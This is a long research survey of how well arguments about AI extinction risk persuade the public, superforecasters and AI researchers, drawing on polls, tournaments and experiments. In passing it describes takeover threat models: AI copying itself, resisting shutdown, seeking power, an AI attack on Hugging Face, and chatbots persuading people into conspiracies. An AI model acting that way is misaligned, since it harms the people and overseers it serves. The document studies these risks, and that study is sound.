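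The way people entered their answers also affected their estimates. They gave lower estimates when they chose from buttons, possibly because options such as "under 1%" made a low answer seem reasonable. With a slider, more people changed their estimates, both up and down, probably because they couldn't select exactly the same value twice. One person rated an argument 4 out of 5 but cut their estimate from 26% to zero. Any study that counts everyone whose estimate changed will include cases like these.

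The argument that experts are worried was the least effective at raising readers' estimates. A commenter suggested this was because the text gave 5% as an example of an expert's estimate. A reader who had started at 24% would learn that they were more worried than the experts, and could reasonably lower their estimate.

The effect of counterarguments matters because the more honest introductions include them. Burden and colleagues set out the weak points of the older case for AI risk, and Ord calls the case speculative. But the poll listed objections without replies, whereas a good book would answer them. At Harvard, Kestin raised objections, Soares answered them, and estimates still went up. Another commenter on the poll suggested adding a reply after each counterargument, which would show whether people lower their estimates because the objections are good or just because they were shown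 some.

### Do some messages work better than others?

The largest experiments used the shortest texts. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed 10,800 people news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described the harm it already does, or emphasised its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi published their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which still worried them much more.

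This is better evidence than the polls above that even brief material can have some effect. It also helps answer the objection that talk of extinction distracts from real harms. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the result counts against individuals being distracted, but it leaves open whether governments and funders are.

Campaigners mostly want to know which message to use. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans, who saw four at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall. Trippenbach and colleagues say this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and care less about things they can't connect with their own lives.

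The survey didn't test these reasons or measure whether anyone's beliefs changed. In a forced choice, some theme has to come last, even if all six are persuasive, so the result doesn't conflict with Hoes and Gilardi's. But it suggests that many people would rather hear about something other than extinction, which matters to an author who wants them to pick up a book on it.

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the consultancy Engagious, describes tests in which groups of conservatives and liberals used dials to react to a script as they listened. In July 2026, the script said that people should worry about catastrophic risks because heads of AI companies, such as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of the attack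 on Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard of. Engagious reports that the story had a sizeable effect and that people stopped dismissing future risks as scaremongering.

Engagious used no control and doesn't report how large the effect or the groups were. It also made other changes to the script between the two rounds, including adding an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction. Still, the result is plausible. An example of something that has happened answers the objection that a long argument isn't evidence, while a warning from Altman or Amodei invites Gebru's question about why anyone should trust people who make money from AI. The participants supported specific regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaigner might not need to change their minds about extinction.

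Less dramatic stories may also work better. In the AI Impacts poll, arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand did best, ahead of those about AI systems as a new kind of agent. Among Wilson's texts, a story about people gradually losing control scored highest, though the differences could be due to chance. Both results favour the slow scenarios in *The Era of Global Risk* over Ord's story of an AI that hides thousands of copies of itself. Neither is strong evidence, and they conflict on expert opinion, which came second among Wilson's texts but last in the poll.

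### Chatbots and whole books

A conversation, unlike an essay, can address a person's particular objection. The best evidence that this helps comes from a different subject. According to Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, researchers had more than 2,000 people discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI chatbot. Belief fell by 20% on average, and the drop was still there two months later. It was smaller among people who considered the theory central to how they saw the world.

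*Just the Facts* (2026) compares several versions of the conversation to try to find out why this works. Shorter answers from the chatbot were about as effective as long ones. Telling people beforehand that the chatbot would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. But the conversation worked much less well when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without evidence or reasoned counterargument.

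That should encourage anyone who worries that persuasion is mostly a matter of style, but it may not carry over to AI risk. Someone who thinks the moon landings were faked is wrong about a past event, and a chatbot can show them plenty of facts. The last steps of Ord's argument are about a system that doesn't exist, so a chatbot would have fewer facts to offer. It could cite the July attack, as Engagious did, but only to support the early steps.

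Changing someone's mind also doesn't show that the argument was good. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that a chatbot could raise belief in conspiracy theories about as effectively as it could lower it. So even a perfect trial in which sceptics became more worried about AI wouldn't show whether their worry was justified.

At least one chatbot makes the case for AI risk. Its developer announced it on LessWrong in *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* ("x-risk-pilling" is slang for convincing people that the risk is real). Visitors type in their reasons for doubt and can rate the chatbot's reply on a scale from zero to "completely changed my mind". The developer says that most of the zeros came from people who were already worried, so a zero can mean either that the reply failed to persuade the visitor or that the visitor already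 agreed. In the EA Forum version of the post, the developer admits that people who rate replies may not represent everyone who uses the site.

One visitor told the chatbot that humanity was playing Russian roulette with five of the six chambers loaded, and that this was reason enough to stop. The chatbot kept trying to convince him that all six were loaded. Another said the site made him wary because it was so plainly trying to change his mind. A commenter recommended giving the chatbot to a few hundred paid volunteers and asking them the same questions before and after, which would be an improvement but would still need a control group.

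The evidence on whole books is only anecdotal. In Johnson (2026), *AI Book Club recording of 'If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies'*, members of an online book club discuss the book that Soares was presenting at Harvard. They gave it about three to three and a half stars out of five. Several disliked its certainty about something nobody can be certain of, and one thought the long fictional story in the middle was just bad science fiction. But another member liked the book's decisiveness and said it convinced her that "things can really go wrong". An average rating would hide these opposite reactions to the book's tone.

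These people had chosen to spend Sunday mornings discussing books about AI, and nobody had asked for their views beforehand. One admitted she hadn't finished the book. Another said her brain felt like "mush" after reading several authors with opposite predictions. An experiment that uses a single text won't show this effect, but people who read more than one book on the subject may well feel it.

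### Who moved most, and by how much?

The table compares the four studies that asked for a number before and after.

| Study | Material | People | Control | Average change | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slate Star Codex, 2016 | One long essay | 3,627 | Placebo essay | 0.5 points on a ten-point scale | About two-thirds after a month |
| Georgiadis, 2023 | News article or video | 500 | None | 13.5% to 20.3% | Not tested |
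| AI Impacts, 2024 | One short argument | About 570 | Dummy argument about music | Up about 1.3 percentage points without counterarguments | Not tested |
| Kestin and Soares, 2026 | Talk and discussion, about an hour | 89 | None | 50.5% to 56.9% | Not tested |

The two studies without a control found the largest rises in estimated probability, 6.8 and 6.4 points. Demand effects may account for part of those rises, but a video or an hour's discussion could also easily persuade people more than a short paragraph does. The studies measured different things, too. Georgiadis asked about extinction within a century, while the other two percentages include disempowerment, and Alexander's half-point can't be converted to a probability.

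People who knew least about the subject seem to have changed their views most. At Harvard, the 15 people who had heard only a little about AI risk went up by 12 points on average, and none of them went down. Those who had heard a great deal went up by 3 points. The ten who called themselves experts went down by 4, although only two of them changed their answers. Kestin and Soares waited until after the event to ask people how much they had already heard, so hearing many new arguments might have led some to rate their earlier knowledge lower. The pattern was weaker among Alexander's readers. Those with little familiarity rose by 0.8 points, compared with 0.5 overall, and he thought the difference was too small to mean much.

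But newcomers differ from AI sceptics. Someone who has never thought about AI and extinction may guess 20%, while a sceptic may have read a lot about it and settled on 0.1%. The average can rise a good deal without the sceptics changing their estimates. If 30 people out of 100 stay at 0.1% and the other 70 go up by 10 points, the average goes up by 7 points.

Kestin and Soares found no significant link between people's first estimates and whether they changed them. That is slightly encouraging for anyone hoping to persuade sceptics. But people who think the idea is absurd seldom attend a talk called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and an audience whose first estimates averaged 50% probably included very few of them.

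## Do sceptical researchers and forecasters change their views?

The Forecasting Research Institute has run two projects in which AI sceptics, most of them superforecasters, argued with people who fear an AI catastrophe. The arguments lasted about four months in the first project and eight weeks in the second, and the sceptics as a group barely changed their views. Three smaller studies have looked at AI researchers, who may be a little easier to persuade, though the evidence is weaker.

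### A tournament with prizes for persuasion

Forecasting tournaments usually pay people for being right. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warned that this suits existential risk badly, partly because it takes so long to find out who was right. Nobody could be paid after human extinction, and survival to 2100 would reveal very little about whose forecast was better. If one forecaster gives AI a 0.4% chance of wiping out humanity by then and another gives it 3%, they give survival 99.6% and 97%, so survival would favour the first by a factor of only 1.03.

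The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Roughly half were superforecasters, and the others were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of deliberation, with rewards for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts. Scott Alexander adds on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that participants could also earn money by forecasting smaller events, such as a limited nuclear exchange, or by predicting each other's forecasts. To predict each other's forecasts well, they had to understand views they didn't share.

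The tournament defined a catastrophe by the 10% rule, with a five-year limit, and extinction as an event that left fewer than 5,000 people alive. The table gives median forecasts for 2100. The figures for AI and nuclear war come from experts on those subjects.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
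| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% | 5.6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, which is true in percentage points. But the experts thought nuclear extinction was about seven times as likely as the superforecasters did, nearly the same ratio as for AI. People who gave high estimates for one risk also tended to give high estimates for the others, so part of the dispute about AI is probably a wider dispute about how easily anything could kill everyone.

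Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion changed few minds, even among the most active participants, and that neither side materially changed the other's views.

The superforecasters mostly doubted that advanced AI would cause extinction, not that it would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked them to assume that somebody would build AGI by 2070, and their median forecast for extinction by AI rose from 0.38% to 1%. They could therefore accept the first of Ord's six steps and still think there was a 99% chance that the rest would not end in extinction this century. In May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the institute asked a few participants again, and most of them kept their forecasts.

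### Why the arguments didn't land

The tournament's design may explain some of the failure. In an account that Alexander quotes, Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, said he thought that 59 questions spread participants' efforts to persuade each other too thinly. The organisers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15 of them, but he would have preferred to argue about a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. He noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise, although he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants.

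Many of the superforecasters McCluskey met suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, as earlier progress had been. His main success was with someone who found it a great mystery how an AI could understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of causation, and the man began to think the problem might be solvable. He probably had other doubts that they didn't get to discuss.

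Participants who commented on the institute's announcement had similar complaints. One spent about 90 minutes on a first forecast for a single pandemic question and often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. His team had a dozen members, most of them anonymous. Another said he had often learned from conversations with people who disagreed with him, but doubted that he had ever done so in a comment thread.

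Karger and colleagues put more of the blame on the participants. They would find the result puzzling if people had weighed the clues methodically, but less so if people had looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, especially on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other participants were about the long run.

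The first observation has an innocent explanation, since someone who thinks the danger begins when AI passes a threshold in 2045 has no reason to make unusual forecasts for 2024. The second is harder to excuse, because these participants had spent months reading the others' arguments and could earn money by correctly predicting the others' forecasts.

Alexander wasn't a participant, but he lowered his own estimate of the chance of extinction by AI from 33% to between 20% and 25% because so many capable people disagreed with him. He would have lowered it further if McCluskey's account had not convinced him that many of the sceptics' arguments were poor. When the institute's second project produced a similar result, he wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he wouldn't keep lowering his estimate with every new study.

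### Who was right about the near future?

By the middle of 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Four of these questions were about AI, and both groups had underestimated its progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with AI systems' scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Experts had given AI a 21%, 25% and 44% chance, respectively, of reaching those scores, and superforecasters had given it 9%, 7% and 20%. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Experts had put the chance of this at 8.6% and superforecasters at 2.3%.

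The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

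Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical individual forecaster did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but not enough to beat the assumption that trends would continue.

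The institute also looked for a link between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risk, and the correlations were all close to zero. So neither sceptics nor people who fear an AI takeover can claim that the most accurate forecasters in the tournament shared their view. Superforecasters did underestimate AI progress more than experts did, but someone who was wrong about the speed of progress may still be right that AI will not kill everyone. Four questions are also very few to judge accuracy by.

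The next large set of answers is due in 2030. One question is whether Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance, and superforecasters 1%.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The institute's second project, in April and May 2023, was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 people who gave AI a very low chance of causing an existential catastrophe and 11 who gave it a high one. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and two were experts in a relevant field. The concerned participants were experts whom the institute found through the effective altruism community and through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

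The sceptics and the concerned participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting, writing to one another and talking on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. Here "existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below one million.

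At the start, the median sceptic gave AI a 0.10% chance of causing such a catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. The gap in percentage points shrank by about a fifth, nearly all of it because the concerned group became less worried. It is unclear how much the sceptics' arguments contributed, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to politicians and the public having begun to pay attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

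The 11 experienced forecasters gave AI a 0.12% chance, but several of them still found it alarming. One sceptic thought that 1% was a high risk. Another thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying was as good a reason to act as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high".

### Did they misunderstand each other?

The Forecasting Research Institute tested four explanations for the gap. The simplest was that the participants were careless or had failed to grasp the other side's case. It found moderate evidence against this, since people put in long hours and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. One reader of the results disputed the last point. He noted that the concerned group began its own summary with the claim that human survival requires many things to go right, some of which look unlikely, and that the sceptics' summary of the concerned position left this out.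 If he is right, the sceptics understood most of the steps in the argument but missed that, for the concerned group, survival was the outcome that needed explaining.

The second explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen in the next few years. The institute asked them to look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's view of the larger dispute. It preferred questions that would be answered by 2030, and then measured how much each answer should change people's views.

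A consistent forecaster can't expect to be persuaded in a particular direction. In one of the institute's examples, a sceptic gives AI catastrophe a 1% chance and thinks there is a 20% chance of some warning sign by 2030. The sceptic will go up to 3.37% if the sign appears and down to 0.41% if it doesn't, and the average of these, weighted by their probabilities, is still 1%. A concerned person at 25% might be waiting for good news instead. If the news has a 20% chance of arriving and would cut the forecast to 6.2%, then the forecast must rise to 29.7% if it doesn't arrive.

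Resolving the best crux they found that mattered to both groups would be expected to shrink the gap between two typical opponents from 22.7 points to 21.5, or by about 5%. So most of the disagreement about 2100 would probably remain in 2030, whatever happened in between. The institute points out that this isn't so surprising, because if one short-term question could settle the dispute, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

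### What would change their minds?

That crux was whether METR, or a similar group, would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would become more worried if such a group found this, and the concerned group would become somewhat less worried if several more years of progress produced no such abilities.

Resolving a crux that both sides accept can still leave them further apart. In an invented example, a finding raises a sceptic's estimate of the risk from 1% to 5.5% and a concerned person's from 20% to 28%. The sceptic's estimate has grown more than fivefold, but the gap has widened from 19 points to 22.5. Someone who wants governments to act might still count this as progress because both estimates rose.

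Apart from that question, the groups mostly cared about different things. The concerned participants' strongest cruxes were about progress in alignment research. The sceptics' were about whether anyone would develop new lethal technologies and whether an AI would be seen seeking power in a harmful way. Familiar topics of debate, such as AI's near-term effect on the economy and progress in many of its abilities, were weak cruxes. This fits what happened to the superforecasters in the tournament, who were badly wrong about AI at the Mathematical Olympiad but whose doubts did not depend on whether AI was good at mathematics.

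The sceptics typically found theoretical arguments for AI risk unpersuasive, but trusted demonstrations that confirmed the theory. Like Cegłowski, they tended to doubt that reasoning with many steps is much use for predicting the future, while the concerned group gave it more weight. One commenter thought this difference might have nothing to do with temperament. Nobody has built AGI before, so people who expect it to be safe can point to a long record of nothing going wrong, while people who expect a disaster have to explain why the future will be different, which is bound to take several steps. Another commenter replied that this may be true, but long arguments about the future are still usually wrong.

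The attack on Hugging Face is the most obvious event since 2023 that might count, but breaking into another company is different from an AI copying itself to avoid being switched off.

The wording of the question is also open to dispute. One reader noticed that the abilities it covers differ greatly in difficulty. An ordinary programmer could arrange for a system to start a new copy of itself when somebody shuts one down, while a system that breaks into secure computing clusters and runs across them might take a team of engineers. The attack was a step towards the harder version, but probably not enough to settle the question. Even a clear "yes" would not show that the sceptics had changed their minds, because in 2023 they only predicted that they would. Someone would have to ask them again.

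### Closer over a thousand years

The institute found substantial evidence for the third explanation, that the groups disagreed about the long run. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, with median estimates of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. The disagreement therefore did not arise because sceptics thought advanced AI was impossible.

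The two groups differed on what would follow. The institute asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought an AI would need strong physical as well as mental abilities to do severe harm, or that many small tasks would still need people. The sceptics were also more inclined to think that killing every human would be hard even for an advanced AI, and that society would respond adequately to the danger.

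The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were close. The institute asked for the probability of at least one of several bad outcomes, including extinction caused by AI, a misaligned AI halving the population, and AI causing average well-being to fall below 4 out of 10. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

This comparison covers a longer period and broader outcomes than the main question. Answers to a separate question suggest that the period matters more. When the institute asked about an event before 2100 that killed more than 60% of humanity within five years, which is much less severe than extinction, the sceptics still put the probability at 1% and the concerned group at 32%. But that question covered only mass death, so the answers don't show how much of the agreement over a thousand years comes from counting futures in which people survive but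 live badly.

A sceptic who gives 0.12% for this century and 30% for the millennium does not find the idea of AI catastrophe absurd, so the practical dispute is about urgency. If the dangerous period begins around 2450 rather than 2045, people have centuries to study real systems before the worst can happen, and it would be reasonable to wait for better evidence. Many participants on both sides also said they had little confidence in any forecast of such distant events.

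The fourth explanation was that the groups had different worldviews, and the institute found that disputes about AI often led back to these. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started, like Ord, from the power of humans over other species, and pointed out that many large mammals had died out after humans arrived. The groups were relying on different precedents, and news about AI will not show which is the right one until fairly late.

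### What do AI researchers do with the arguments?

Superforecasters are useful to study because they have track records, but most don't build AI. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences. Gates supported work on AI safety and presented the main arguments for it, including the argument that a highly intelligent system would try to avoid being switched off. The researchers were fairly evenly split on whether the arguments were valid. Three-quarters said at some point that they expected something like AGI eventually, though some of them thought it would take more than 200 years.

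Five or six months later, 51% of those Gates contacted again reported that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% that it had led them to do something new at work. These are high figures for a single conversation, and dropout is a much smaller problem than it was for Slate Star Codex, since 95% of participants replied to the follow-up. But a lasting effect on someone's beliefs doesn't necessarily mean they became more worried. The study also had no control group, and demand effects were likely because the person asking had tried to interest participants in the subject.

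During the interviews, 24 of the 58 people Gates asked said they had changed their minds about something. Gates tended not to ask people who seemed very unlikely to have done so, especially if they were frustrated, which inflates the share. The most concrete sign of changed views is that, of the 30 researchers who said at some point that AGI would never happen, nine also gave a date by which it might. Gates's impression was that people who had not thought about the question before were the most likely to revise their answers, which matches the pattern at Harvard.

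Gates and Collin Burns then asked 28 researchers to rate how much they liked, agreed with and learned from introductory texts and talks. A series of blog posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ranked first, and essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, which many effective altruists admire, ranked last. The researchers preferred technical material by people in their own field. They complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and asked for empirical evidence.

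The study measured what researchers enjoy reading, not whether their opinions changed, so it doesn't show that handing out Steinhardt's posts would persuade them. The posts say little about AI risk until near the end and make no explicit claim about existential risk, so researchers may have liked them because they contained less to disagree with. The study also can't separate the effect of the argument from that of the author's reputation. A reader suggested swapping the names on the essays to find out whether the same words seem less "speculative" under a respected researcher's name.

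### Tools and agents

Severin Field came closest to a proper experiment on researchers. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, he asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements, such as "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". He then randomly assigned them one of four short readings and asked again. One was by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, and another was by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who described a dramatic near future. The third was an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, mostly about other technologies. The control was a magazine article about preventing misuse of AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction.

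Readers liked Russell's text best. Their answers moved slightly towards more concern, but Field could not distinguish the change from chance. This is weak evidence that the readings had no effect, because only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. An effect as small as the one on Alexander's readers would have been very hard to detect in Field's survey. The result mainly rules out a large change.

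Field found that beliefs fell into two clusters. In the first, which he calls "AI as a controllable tool", people tended to think that future AI would have no goals of its own, that they could switch it off, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. They also tended to want AGI sooner. In the second, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", people tended to expect advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation and to think technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. These are tendencies, and plenty of people fit neither cluster. In the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

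Field noticed that people in the first cluster knew less about AI safety. Nearly two-thirds of all the experts had at most heard the name "instrumental convergence", the term for the tendency Ord relies on, in which capable systems resist shutdown and seek power whatever their goals. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) well, 15% thought people could always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

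People who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Only around 25 people knew scalable oversight well, so the 15% is about four people. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a Cambridge fellowship that Field took part in, and they knew the vocabulary and worried about the risk because of their work. People probably also read about AI safety because they are already worried.

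One respondent complained about the reading, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Explaining the vocabulary would not have done much to answer that objection.

### Would more reading help?

Unfamiliarity probably explains some scepticism among AI researchers, and a good introduction could help there. Some of Gates's interviewees had never considered when AGI might arrive. But unfamiliarity does not explain the scepticism of the 2023 sceptics. They spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, far longer than it takes to read *The Precipice*, and could set out their opponents' case at the end.

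One commenter, who had taken part himself, objected that the institute had picked these sceptics because they disagreed, so their stubbornness is weak evidence about superforecasters in general. Another replied that the larger tournament had not selected for scepticism and that few people had changed their views there either. One of the two experts in the sceptical group still found the experiment informative, because if the sceptics' early thinking had been flawed, weeks of debate might have raised their estimates by a few points. That seems right, but with 11 people on each side, the experiment is only an informative case study.

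The same problem affects the worried side. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often than the superforecasters (51% versus 19%), and those who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. In the 2023 project, people close to the funder recommended the concerned participants. Among researchers, Field got replies from about a tenth of those he invited, and people like Dietterich, who find the framing objectionable, tend not to answer. So nobody knows how the firmest sceptics would respond to a serious attempt to persuade them.

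Worldview is the explanation that best fits the 2023 results, but it is also the vaguest. Showing that the concerned group really trusts long arguments more would require testing them on a subject in which they have no stake. A commenter pointed out that if they accept such arguments only about AI, the difference is special pleading. The institute lists this as a question for future research and also raises personality as a possible explanation, since the sceptics met more deadlines and answered more emails.

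It is fairly normal for experts who disagree not to converge. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, researchers asked scholars from many adversarial collaborations whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported that someone had, 24% that nobody had, and 41% that it was complicated. Scholars rarely gave up their original theory, but they often ended with a better idea of when each side's theory applied. The participants in the 2023 project arguably did too, since they learned that they disagreed more about when AI would be dangerous than about whether it would be.

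Only the explanation based on the type of evidence can be clearly tested, because the sceptics said in advance what would change their minds. It has hardly been tested so far. GPT-4 came out just before the 2023 project and the sceptics barely changed their views, but they had not named better chatbots as the evidence they wanted. The reactions to the Hugging Face story in Engagious's sessions are also a weak test, because those groups were not experienced forecasters with a view to defend.

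One of the most informative cruxes for both groups in 2023 was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The institute thinks people would mostly take such a change as a sign that something important had happened, and that conformity would matter less. Either way, a group of sceptics is hard to persuade if each is partly waiting for the others, because an argument that several of them find fairly good may still change none of their forecasts.

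## Does setting AI beside other catastrophes make the case more convincing?

The participants in the 2023 project spent eight weeks arguing about AI, whereas someone who reads *The Precipice* from the beginning reaches AI only after asteroids, nuclear war and climate change, and may judge it differently as a result. None of the persuasion experiments described so far tested whether this helps, because none gave people a book, course or text about several risks. The 2022 tournament came closest. Its participants discussed several risks and few changed their minds, but it had no control group, and forecasting for prizes differs greatly from reading an introduction. The remaining evidence comes from polls and from experiments with headlines about AI.

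### Borrowed credibility or an unflattering contrast

Most people already accept that nuclear war could be a global catastrophe, so an author can use it to teach ideas that also apply to AI. For example, a 1% chance of war each year adds up to a 63% chance over a century. A reader who understands this is less likely to dismiss a small annual risk from AI.

Comparing risks also helps readers judge small probabilities. The median sceptic in the 2023 project gave an AI catastrophe a 0.12% chance. That is slightly more than Ord's estimate for nuclear war and 1,200 times his estimate for asteroids and comets, though the periods and definitions don't match exactly. A sceptic who thinks governments are right to track asteroids would have to explain why AI deserves less attention. They could fairly answer that tracking asteroids is cheap and known to work.

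Price (2024), a philosopher who co-founded the Cambridge centre behind *The Era of Global Risk*, takes his comparisons from engineering in *Big bang, low bar*. He argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals in cold weather. Managers were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster, while NASA engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the risk was about 1 in 100.

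Price suggests that the acceptable risk from AI should be no higher than that of commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights. The sceptics' 0.12% is 12,000 times higher, though it covers most of a century rather than a single flight. Ord's estimate for supervolcanoes would also be far above this limit. So the argument is a good reason to take AI seriously, but a government can't use it to decide how to divide its money between AI and volcanoes.

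The comparison could also hurt the case for AI risk. Hiroshima and impact craters are evidence of what nuclear weapons and asteroids can do, while the case for an AI takeover still depends on a long argument. A reader who has just finished a chapter on documented near misses may notice the difference more than someone who reads about AI alone. Ord's list makes this worse, because it gives the risk with the least evidence the highest probability, a hundred times that of nuclear war. A sceptic might conclude that Ord is bad at estimating risks in general.

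Introductions also tend to come with a philosophy, and a reader who thinks it is absurd to count trillions of future people may reject the chapter on AI too, although the chapter doesn't depend on that count. Some people may also be more inclined than others to believe in catastrophes, as the tournament forecasts suggested. When YouGov asked Americans in 2023 about nine possible causes of human extinction, one in ten were at least somewhat concerned about all nine, and 17% about none. A book about several risks might appeal mostly to the first group.

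### The sentence about pandemics and nuclear war

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published the best-known comparison, a one-sentence statement that preventing human extinction by AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and ...". Hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

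A few days later the research organisation Rethink Priorities polled 2,407 American adults and published the results on the EA Forum. After adjusting the sample to match the population, it estimated that 59% of adults agreed with the sentence and 26% disagreed. Kestin and Soares used the same sentence at Harvard, where nearly everyone in the audience agreed with it before the talk.

People can agree with the sentence without being very worried about AI. In the same poll, 68% said that in their daily lives they worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 15%, but the most common answer was around 1%, and 13% of people gave zero. Rethink Priorities warned that people who agree with the sentence may not support policies that would make AI as high a priority as pandemics.

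Rethink Priorities' later study, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, points out that people could take the statement to mean that AI is as important as nuclear war, that it is roughly in the same class, or only that it belongs somewhere in a general portfolio of risks. Someone who gives AI a 0.1% chance of causing extinction could accept the last reading. Neither the poll nor the Harvard survey varied the wording, so neither can show how many people would have agreed if the statement had left out pandemics and nuclear war.

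### What people who disagreed said

For the later study, Rethink Priorities asked a new sample to explain their answers and sorted the comments of the 31% who disagreed. These people are the closest thing to AI sceptics in any of the polls, although some were quite worried about other harms from AI.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
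| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of it | 5% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |

People who disagreed with the sentence could give more than one reason. The most common reason was about AI's rank among the world's problems, and many people objected to the comparison. "It's not nuclear war bad", wrote one. Another accepted that AI "isn't inherently good" but thought it unfair to put it on the same scale as world crises. These objections are the best evidence that the comparison can backfire. About 11% of the whole sample (36% of 31%) disagreed and mentioned other priorities.

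These answers are limited evidence, because the sentence asked people to think about priorities and it is not surprising that they wrote about them. As Rethink Priorities notes, someone can reject the comparison with nuclear war and be just as worried about AI as before. Some of these people might also have disagreed with a sentence about AI alone and given a different reason.

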